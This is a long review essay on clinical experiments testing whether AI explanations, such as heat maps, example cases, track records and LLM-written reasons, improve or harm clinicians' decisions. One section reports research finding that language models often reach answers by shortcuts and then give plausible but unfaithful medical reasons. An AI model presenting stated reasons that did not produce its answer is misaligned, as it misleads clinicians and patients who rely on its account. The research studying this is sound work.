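Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps may therefore have reduced this loss by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a loss 2.7 points larger to one 7.2 points smaller.

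This was a favourable test for heat maps, because the clue was on the screen and a trained reader could have recognised it, but most of the harm remained.

Later studies give little reason to expect more from explanations. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, according to a review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The review also describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details reduced overreliance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in a study published in August 2026 did best with the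 prediction alone.

One plausible reason is that a clinician has to know what an odd heat map means before she can act on it. If she sees a highlighted patch over the shoulder, she might conclude that the model is biased, that heat maps are imprecise, or that the model has detected something she can't see. Only the first conclusion would lead her to discount the recommendation.

### The trial behind a headline

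Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports on a randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 novices (other physicians and medical trainees) each checked 50 head scans for bleeding. They worked without AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction and markings on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to describe the same trial, adds that the participants came from ten countries.

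The headline finding is based on an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy. If clinicians working alone were right 80% of the time, that ratio would correspond to about 88% accuracy with the AI. But it compares correct, explained advice with no AI at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the markings or cover cases where the AI was wrong. Yesil reports only one comparison between explained and plain predictions, in which participants rated the explained ones slightly more useful.

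Yesil also reports that underreliance did more damage than overreliance. That depends partly on how often the AI was right, because clinicians had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, users without an explanation made 240 errors of underreliance and 100 of overreliance. If the model had been right only half the time, the same error rates would have produced 150 errors of underreliance and 250 of overreliance.

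The finding is still useful to a hospital with an accurate model, where the more common problem may be that clinicians ignore the model's recommendations. If so, markings that persuade them to accept those recommendations would do some good, as long as the model stays accurate.

### Beginners and specialists

Explanations might help less experienced clinicians more, since they have more to learn from being shown where to look. Yesil reports that novices especially found the explained predictions more useful. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an online experiment with 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists. The internal and emergency physicians benefited from correct explained advice. The radiologists were already accurate in most cases and had little room to improve. The analysis covered only six cases,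 and a benefit from correct advice doesn't show how either group would respond to incorrect advice.

The melanoma studies, if anything, suggest the opposite. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanation, and those who rarely used dermoscopy lost accuracy. The 2025 study found no relation between years of experience and benefit from the explanation. A list of dermoscopic signs is probably most useful to people who can recognise them, while an outline around a bleed probably requires less knowledge.

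In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately with an AI system that explained its recommendations. Senior clinicians' accuracy hardly improved, but both groups became more confident.

Their system, which a hospital in Shanghai has used since December 2022, shows a recommended dose and, if the clinician clicks for it, the ten most important reasons. The method behind the reasons, the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, shows the interactions that SHAP can hide. In the earlier example, where the model gave 40% with neither age nor C-reactive protein, 50% with either one and 80% with both, the index first credits each input with what it adds alone, 10 points, and then gives the pair

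80 − 50 − 50 + 40 = 20 points

for occurring together. The clinician can see that half of the increase depends on the combination.

They then changed the explanations to fit medical knowledge. Three experts reviewed them repeatedly, and engineers turned the experts' objections into constraints. The algorithm now chooses the reasons that minimise

misfit to the model + λ × conflict with medical knowledge

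where λ sets how much the constraints count. If λ is zero, the reasons depend only on how the model behaves. As λ grows, the reasons fit the experts' beliefs better and may fit the model less well.

Experts rated the revised explanations as more correct, but they judged correctness by consistency with guidelines and their own expertise. If the model raised a dose for an absurd reason, a revised explanation could give a sensible reason instead, and the clinician would lose the clue that Jabbour and colleagues gave their participants. It would be safer to apply the constraints to the model itself, so that it stops using absurd reasons, and then explain it without embellishment.

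### What "23 of 34" counts

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Thirty-four explicitly measured decisions, and the reviewers classified the results as positive in 23, mixed in six, showing no effect in four and negative in one. They counted improvements over either a recommendation without an explanation or no AI at all, so some of the positive results may reflect the benefit of the recommendation rather than the explanation. They do not report in the main text how many of the 23 studies used each comparison.

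In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the heat map added no statistically significant improvement, but the review counts this as a positive result. Of the decisions neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

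These are the results from experiments that measured accuracy with and without the explanation:

| Experiment | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Respiratory failure, sound model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

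In every row, the last column is 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than the one before it. Explanations may well have a small real benefit, but in the first three experiments they always came last, so practice could account for some of the gain. Only the 2025 melanoma study found a clearly significant difference. Two other experiments in the review don't fit the pattern. Sixteen orthopaedists did no better when they saw coloured heat maps with the prediction, and 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

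The evidence is generally of low quality. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. Their search also missed both melanoma studies. There is even less evidence from outside specialist reading rooms. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for imaging at places such as the bedside or a village clinic. Two gave users explanations, and neither tested whether the explanations affected decisions.

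Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases and other examples look more promising than heat maps. Their best-rated evidence, an experiment by Mertes and colleagues with 118 participants, compared two kinds of heat map with counterfactual images, which are altered just enough to change the model's output. People who saw the counterfactual images understood the model better and trusted it more. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust does not show that decisions improved.

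The other evidence for examples comes from small groups of clinicians. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a highlighted image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. We would expect this from the experiments on considering alternatives, but ten people are too few to establish it.

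Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations help clinicians resist wrong advice. Two found a benefit, both with displays designed to make clinicians compare cases or arguments, and two found harm. One of the latter, the Pavia study, had no comparison without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the harm.

### Trusting the test results instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals should stop relying on explanations of single outputs. They point out that an explanation may misrepresent how the model works, and that the clinician has to guess what the explanation means. They would rather have developers test models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and use explanations to look for faults across many cases.

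In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher London argues for putting accuracy first by comparing AI models to drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He adds that medical theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong, so demanding explanations can favour a plausible method over an accurate one. He thinks developers should validate a model for a particular task, and hospitals should use it only for that task.

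The experiments support the first half of this case. Explanations have rarely helped clinicians catch errors, but they have increased clinicians' trust in the models. Chanda and colleagues reply to Ghassemi that validation matters, but doctors also need transparency to build justified trust. Their own 2024 results do not fit that reply well, since trust rose by 18% with no significant gain in accuracy.

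A validation study reports a model's average accuracy, which may not hold for a particular patient. Suppose a model for reading chest X-rays is right for 900 of 1,000 test patients. It is right for 855 of the 900 who have never had lung surgery, or 95%, but for only 45 of the 100 who have. The published accuracy of 90% is true and useful to a hospital choosing a model. However, a physician whose patient had part of a lung removed last year can't tell from that figure that the model is wrong more often than not for such patients.

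The drug analogy is weaker here too. An aspirin trial also gives an average, but a doctor can watch how her patient responds and stop the drug if his stomach bleeds. With a diagnosis, she may have to act before she gets any feedback like that.

Developers should test the model separately on patients who have had lung surgery, as defenders of validation can argue, and the result would be more useful to her than a heat map. But nobody can list every kind of exception in advance. Once developers report accuracy for ever smaller groups, the obvious next step is to report it for patients like the current one.

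### How the model did on patients like this one

A system could find the past patients most similar to the current one and show how often the model's recommendations for them turned out to be right. For the patient with part of a lung missing, the display might read, "The model was right for 18 of the 40 most similar patients." The developers would have to leave these patients out of the training data, because a model does better on cases it was trained on.

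Showing a physician whether the model was right about similar patients helps her decide whether to follow its recommendation, which is what she most needs to decide. When similar cases are shown as an explanation, she learns what happened to those patients but not whether the model got them right. Seeing the model's past results also doesn't require her to guess what a red patch on a heat map means.

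In the invented example, a physician who accepts every recommendation is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients. Suppose she would be right for 70% of the surgical patients on her own. If the display leads her to use her own judgement for them and accept the model's recommendations for everyone else, she could be right for 70 surgical patients and 855 others, or 925 in total. Her discernment would also improve, because the recommendations she now questions are the ones most likely to be wrong.

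Such a display can rest on very few cases. With 18 right out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. With only ten similar patients, the range would be roughly 15% to 75%, which is too wide to be much use. A system can get more cases by accepting patients who are less alike, but then its estimate moves back towards the average it was meant to replace. Rare patients, who need this information most, have the fewest similar cases.

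The display's usefulness also depends on how well the system matches patients. If the records don't include lung surgery, the system will show the 95% figure for people with intact lungs. That would be worse than no display, because it would look like evidence about her patient in particular.

Clinicians may also pay little attention to a model's estimate of its own certainty. In the explanation phase of the 2024 melanoma study, they were also shown this estimate. Their trust averaged 6.95 for high-certainty predictions and 6.96 for low-certainty ones, and their confidence in their own diagnoses differed only slightly, at 7.82 and 7.69. Clinicians might give more weight to a record of the model's past mistakes, since it refers to real patients, but that needs testing. Only two of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested any display based on uncertainty.

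A good test would randomly assign clinicians to see the recommendation alone or with the model's track record, and would include enough patients for whom that record was poor. If the display works, clinicians should follow the model less for those patients without also following it less for the rest.

For the man in Pavia, the display might show that the model had been right for 31 of 40 similar patients. The other nine might include people with old scars or a harmless cause of inflammation, but his physician couldn't tell from the display whether he was one of them. She would know that about one in four such recommendations was wrong, which is a fair reason to look for the old X-ray before admitting him.

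## Written explanations from language models

A written explanation appears to tell the clinician what the model detected, whereas a heat map leaves her to guess. But even if every fact in a paragraph recommending that the man in Pavia be admitted were true, the recommendation could still be wrong because of the scar and the gout.

A language model could have written an equally smooth argument for "Home", citing the man's normal white cell count, his lack of heart disease, and the fact that the cloudy area covers only the base of one lung. When people explain things, hedging and hesitation often reveal a weak case, but a language model can write with the same assurance whether its case is weak or strong.

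### How a good paragraph shifts a belief

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how written explanations affect their reader. The model starts with a reader who sees only a recommendation.

Suppose a question has *n* possible answers, one of them right, and the AI recommends one. Let *p* be the probability that the reader gave this answer beforehand. The AI is right with probability *μ*, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to pick any of the other *n* − 1 answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the recommended answer a new probability of

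*p* × *μ* / [*p* × *μ* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *μ*) / (*n* − 1)]

In their experiment there were five answers and the AI was right about 73% of the time. A reader who had given the recommended answer 30% should therefore raise it to

0.3 × 0.73 / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27 / 4) ≈ 82%

Now add an explanation, *e*. Let *q*(*e*), a number from 0 to 1, be how good the explanation seems to the reader, and let *λ* be how strongly she responds to good explanations. In the model, she multiplies *p* × *μ*, in both places where it appears, by

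exp(*λ* × *q*(*e*))

If *λ* is zero, she ignores the prose and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. If *λ* is 1 and *q*(*e*) is 0.7, the factor is about 2, and her final probability is 90% instead of 82%.

That extra confidence would be justified if right recommendations came with better explanations. Khanna and colleagues assume that *q*(*e*) is on average the same for right and wrong recommendations, because a language model writes its explanation from the case and its own recommendation, without access to the correct answer. Under this assumption, explanations push the reader towards the recommended answer equally hard, on average, whether or not that answer is right.

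If a reader assigns a 60% probability to the right drug and 10% to each of the other four, and the AI recommends one of the wrong ones, then by Bayes' rule her probability for the right drug should fall to about 30%. If an explanation doubles the weight of the recommendation, it falls to 20%.

### 3,855 decisions about drugs

Khanna and colleagues tested these predictions on 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a large teaching hospital in China. Each student read 15 short cases from a bank of exam questions and divided 100 percentage points among five listed drugs. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and divided the points again. About half the students also saw a written explanation. The payment rule rewarded students most for reporting their honest beliefs.

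One case involved a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, slightly high LDL cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another kind of blood fat. GPT-4o assigned 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. It described atorvastatin as a first-line drug with proven benefit and fenofibrate as particularly effective for severely high triglycerides. An explanation favoring fenofibrate could have used the same facts.

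"Accuracy" in the results means the probability that students gave the right drug after they saw the recommendation:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Since the AI was right in about 73% of cases, the explanations had a net benefit of

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

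The benefit disappears when *μ* × 6.3 equals (1 − *μ*) × 4.9, which happens at

*μ* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) ≈ 44%

This break-even point assumes that the two effects stay fixed as the AI gets worse. They might not, because students who noticed that a system was often wrong would probably give its explanations less weight. Few hospitals would buy a model that was right only 44% of the time, but a good model can do that badly on one kind of patient. The invented X-ray model was right for 90% of patients overall but only 45% of those who had had lung surgery.

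The gains came mostly from students who had started with the wrong drug, and the losses from those who had started with the right one:

| Student's first choice | AI's recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The second row matters most for safety. These students knew the answer, and the explanation helped persuade them to abandon it. They also became more confident, as the older experiments on explaining a single answer would predict. On a scale where 1 means complete certainty, students' average confidence after wrong advice was 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one.

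Students who read explanations chose the right drug about 71% of the time on average, compared with 68% for students who didn't. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 73.4% of the time. The explanations improved the average by bringing students closer to accepting everything a fairly good model recommended.

### How far to trust the students' results

Part of the 6.3-point gain may have had another cause. When the AI was right, students with explanations changed the probability they gave the recommended drug by an average of 37.0 points, compared with 34.7 for students without explanations. This 2.3-point difference is smaller than the 6.3-point gap between the groups at the end. The group with explanations may have started somewhat ahead, or some students without explanations may have moved away from correct advice.

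Khanna and colleagues also accounted for each student's starting point by calculating how accurate she would have to believe the AI was for Bayes' rule to produce the change she made. Someone who moves from 30% to 85% behaves as if the AI were right about 77% of the time. (The paper's text gives 85% for this example, but its formula gives 77%.) With explanations, students behaved as if the AI's accuracy were 88.2% when it was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. The students therefore trusted the AI too much even when it gave no reasons, and explanations added three or four points to that.

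The experiment also tested a popular safeguard, showing the AI's uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with probabilities. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm from explanations worse. But among students who saw explanations, those who also saw probabilities still chose the right drug more often in these cases (11.6% of the time, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single drug), perhaps because the AI's second choice was sometimes right.

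An exploratory analysis grouped the students by how often their first choices were right and how sure they were. Students who were often right but unsure lost 12.4 points from explanations when the AI was wrong, and had a small net loss. Khanna and colleagues call them "humble experts", but they were students who had scored above the median.

None of the participants were qualified doctors, and they all chose from a list that always contained the right drug. A doctor has to think of the drug herself and can ask the patient whether he has taken it before.

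The paper's monetary estimates deserve little weight. It values compulsory explanations at $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and explanations shown only to less competent physicians at $2.59 billion. It reaches these figures by extrapolating from students' exam answers to 500 million diagnoses a year, at $11,000 per error. The figures also do not follow from the paper's formula, since 3.3% of 500 million, multiplied by $11,000, is $181.5 billion.

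### Lay people, students and primary care physicians

Practising doctors may respond differently from students. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students to judge photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the study in August 2026.

Participants all saw an image classifier's prediction, shown with one of the following, chosen at random: the classifier's confidence alone, a heat map, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a written explanation. The explanations came from GPT-4V, a separate language model that can process images, which was used to argue for whatever label the classifier had produced.

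The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary of the published study by the lead author's department, gives the effect of written explanations as a gain of about 13 points when the AI was right and a loss of about 21 when it was wrong. The other figures in this table come from the preprint:

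| Shown with the prediction | Change in lay accuracy, AI right | Change in lay accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | about +13 points | about −21 points |

These changes are relative to having no AI, so they include the effect of the prediction. After subtracting the top row, the written explanation helped by between four and five points when the AI was right and hurt by about six and a half points when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore a little under 60%, compared with 44% for the students choosing drugs. At the AI's actual accuracy of 83%, lay people still did best with written explanations.

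In one case, the classifier had labelled a harmless but unusual mole as a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, a recognised warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often applied loose criteria to features that were only partly present. A lay person can see that a mole is slightly lopsided but can't judge, as a dermatologist might, whether that much asymmetry is normal in a harmless mole. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people even found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

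The physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, from a long list of skin diseases. Columbia DBMI reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. But they gained little from the explanations either. They did best with the prediction alone, and of all the explanation methods, written reasons raised their accuracy the least, as Zewe reports. (HospiMedica's article about clinicians who did best without explanations appears to describe this study.)

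In the preprint, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI's recommendation was wrong, but this is weak evidence that they were catching its mistakes. Their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They deferred to incorrect advice noticeably more than the physicians did. Students and physicians differ in more than training, but the result fits the idea that experience helps clinicians resist incorrect advice.

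### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned when participants saw the AI's output. Some judged each image without the output, then saw it and judged again. Others saw the output with the image, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the output hidden. Everyone therefore had to think about each image twice, making a decision each time.

When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its output first. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred especially strongly to written explanations that came first. The lead author attributes physicians' resistance to the AI to already having a diagnosis in mind, which they can compare with the AI's. A physician who reads the AI's explanation before forming a view has no diagnosis of her own to check it against.

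Someone who has already committed to an answer may stick to it whether the AI is right or wrong, so following the AI less often does not necessarily mean following it more selectively.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from specialists. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. Chance assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

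- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with the reasoning set out step by step

Radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI (p = 0.001). Those who saw a single diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate than the no-AI group, and those who saw a ranked list were 2.5 points more accurate, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

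The 12.2 points include the benefit of GPT-4's diagnosis. Step-by-step reasons had a 7.2-point advantage over the single diagnosis (p = 0.04), but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers. It got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference of one case out of 20. If radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time and would otherwise have missed that case, it would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

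Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists were still more accurate with step-by-step reasons than with either of the other formats. A second analysis included only cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were all correct or all incorrect across the three formats. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The second analysis excludes the cases where the formats differed most, so it may understate the benefit of step-by-step reasons.

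Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasons help physicians notice when the AI is wrong. Their figures for how often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis, or its top-ranked one, allow a check. The table covers cases where the diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong, and the last column is the difference:

| Format | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discernment |
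|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% | 60 points |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 80.0% | 8 points |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 30.4% | 60 points |

Radiologists distinguished right from wrong diagnoses as well with almost no explanation as with step-by-step explanations. The step-by-step format seems better at exposing errors only when compared with the ranked list. Only four of the 20 diagnoses were wrong, so the figures could easily change with other cases. Still, there is no sign here that detailed explanations made these radiologists follow wrong advice more often.

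When the ranked list's first choice was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time. This is surprising, because the list should have reduced overreliance if considering several answers makes people less attached to one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so physicians stop thinking of others. The ranking may also have contributed, because it still marked one answer as the best. These radiologists only had to read a list, while people in the earlier psychological experiments had to work out for themselves how another answer could be true.

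### Text and heat maps in 2024

An earlier experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), compared written explanations with heat maps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, seeing the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI was right in 70% of cases. Its written explanations came from a model much smaller than GPT-4 that had learned to write them from sentences in real radiology reports.

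Averaged over all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. When the AI was wrong, participants who had only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants nevertheless liked text best, and they thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate than the AI with text, although both made the same predictions.

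Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. The ratings matter because an explanation can be true and still mislead. For example, it might correctly describe a cloudy area low in the left lung that the AI has wrongly attributed to bleeding. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the advice with a written explanation than with none.

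The radiologists generally rated explanations as less correct when they came with wrong advice. This is evidence against the assumption that explanations are equally good whether the AI is right or wrong, at least when a specialist is reading. But the assumption is about how good an explanation seems, and the participants made little use of the difference when they had only text.

Text and a heat map together worked best when good explanations came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice. In those cases, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Kayser and colleagues recommend combining the two, but clinicians can't choose to see only those cases.

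### Why the results differ

Expertise probably explains part of the disagreement. Written reasons misled lay people and students, but radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses no more often than those given a single diagnosis. Someone who knows the subject can recognize a bad argument, so *q*(*e*) falls when the recommendation is wrong, and the explanation does less damage. The later melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues also fits this pattern, since its specialists gained a little from named signs. But only Xu and colleagues compared levels of training on the same task, and their physicians, who resisted the written reasons, gained nothing extra from them.

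It may also matter whether the reader can check the reasons against the patient. If an explanation mentions a lesion with a calcified wall, a radiologist can check the scan for it. The medical students could confirm the triglyceride value in the question, which was never in dispute, but they needed knowledge of pharmacology to judge how much it should count in the choice of drug. The clenched fist in the Norwegian video and the college degree at the employment service differ in a similar way. The heat map in the 2024 experiment may have helped by showing readers where to look for what the text described.

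No experiment has directly tested whether clinicians carefully check the reasons in a written explanation, but one result suggests they don't. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasons followed it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was also correct and 94.0% if it wasn't. If they had been checking the reasons carefully, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was incorrect. They may have compared the diagnosis with their own and read the explanation quickly.

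The studies' results also look more different than they are because the comparison groups differ. The radiologists gained 12.2 points over working without AI, while the students gained 3.3 points over seeing the recommendation alone. Compared with the recommendation alone, the radiologists gained at most 7.2 points, partly because their AI gave better answers. Lay people judging moles gained about three points, and the X-ray readers had no significant overall gain. The physicians judging skin diseases did better without the explanation. None of these figures cover open-ended chat, where the clinician can ask the language model about its reasons.

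Timing could explain some of the remaining differences. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. The skin-image result seems to be the opposite, but both make sense if early suggestions have more influence, which would raise accuracy when the suggestion is right and lower it when it is wrong.

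### Did the stated reasons produce the answer?

A reader could evaluate an explanation perfectly and still learn nothing about the AI if the explanation is unfaithful. GPT-4V's explanation could not show why the skin classifier had suspected melanoma, because GPT-4V had taken no part in the prediction. Step-by-step reasoning is more likely to be faithful, because the language model generates the steps first and then generates the answer from text that includes them. But the answer may depend only weakly on the steps, and may also depend on things they leave out.

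One test of a written explanation is to remove a stated reason and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied this test to six language models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named up to five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again.

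In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and her mother had taken lithium. A model chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding, and cited the baby's facial features and heart defect among its reasons. Removing the facial features from the question did not change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of the five concepts it cited changed the answer when removed.

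Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts did so. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

The other reasons may still have influenced the models' answers, despite the 23.3% figure. If a patient has five signs of pneumonia, someone reasoning soundly would still diagnose it with one sign removed. Easy questions tend to include more clues than they need, and the models usually answer them correctly. This could explain why correct answers scored lower, even if the models took no shortcuts.

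In another part of the study, the researchers merely reworded each question, without deliberately removing anything. Averaged over the six models, the answer still changed about 22% of the time, nearly as often as when they deleted a concept the model had cited. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because rewording alters more of the text than a deletion does. But some of the apparent effect of deleting a cited concept may come simply from altering the question. Deleting concepts the model had *not* cited would help to separate the two effects.

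Another result in the study is more troubling for clinicians who treat a model's list of reasons as a record of how it decided. When the researchers asked each model the same question ten times, its answers mostly agreed, but the concepts it cited overlapped by no more than about 13% on average. Some of this variation may come from different wording for the same concept. Even so, a physician who asked again might get the same diagnosis with what looked like different reasons, and would have no way to tell which list, if either, to believe.

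### Why visible reasoning may invite deference

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displaying reasoning is itself a problem. Many AI systems now show users some version of the text they generate before an answer, often as a summary written by another model. The displayed text contains phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which people associate with someone thinking.

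According to Lack and colleagues, a language model's written explanations make it look capable of judging a case. That alone does not make people defer to it, since they don't defer on medical questions to everyone they consider capable of thought. They must also believe that the system knows better, and a long history of presenting computers as objective and superior to doctors encourages that belief. A clinician who holds it may let the AI's reasons replace her own weighing of the evidence, when they should only add to it. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

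They also warn that people generalise from one good performance. A clinician who has read a system's sensible reasoning about pneumonia may trust the system on a rare lung disease that its developers never tested it on.

They think more faithful explanations wouldn't remove the problem, because a faithful account of how a system reached a wrong answer may still persuade. They want developers and teachers to discourage asking AI systems to give users reasons, and they want clinicians to rely on trials that test whether the system improves care.

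Lack and colleagues offer a conceptual argument, not an experiment. It is a plausible explanation of why *λ* is above zero, and the results from lay people and medical students are consistent with it. The results from radiologists are harder to explain, since they read GPT-4's apparent reasoning step by step and followed its wrong diagnoses no more often than colleagues who had read almost none. They may not have believed that GPT-4 knew more about scans than they did, which would fit the argument. If so, the case for withholding reasons is much stronger for a student choosing a drug she has never prescribed than for a specialist reading a familiar kind of scan.

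## Having the clinician reason before seeing the answer, or without it

An AI's wrong answer can mislead even specialists who see it from the start. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

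Rewriting the explanation is one response to this. Another is to change what the clinician has to do before she gets the answer, or to withhold the answer altogether. For the man in Pavia, the main designs would work like this:

| Design | What the physician sees first | What she must produce | When "Hospital" appears | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | His data | Nothing | After a delay | The delay |
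| On demand | His data and a button | A click | When she clicks | Almost none |
| Decide first | His data | Her own decision | After she enters it | Entering a decision, then reconsidering it |
| Explanation only | His data and some reasons | Her decision | Never | Reading the reasons |
| Two arguments | His data and a case for each answer | Her decision | Only as one of two options | Reading both arguments |
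| Her own hypotheses | His data | One or more hypotheses | Never | Entering them and reading the evidence |

### Making people think first

Waiting, clicking and deciding first are all forms of cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they can accept a recommendation. In medicine, the term originally meant a habit doctors could learn of noticing situations where intuition often fails and reasoning through them deliberately. Teaching the habit has had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Jenkins found that mental health professionals diagnosed written cases more accurately after training in cognitive errors, but Sherbino found that training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors. When the forcing is built into an interface, nobody needs to remember the habit.

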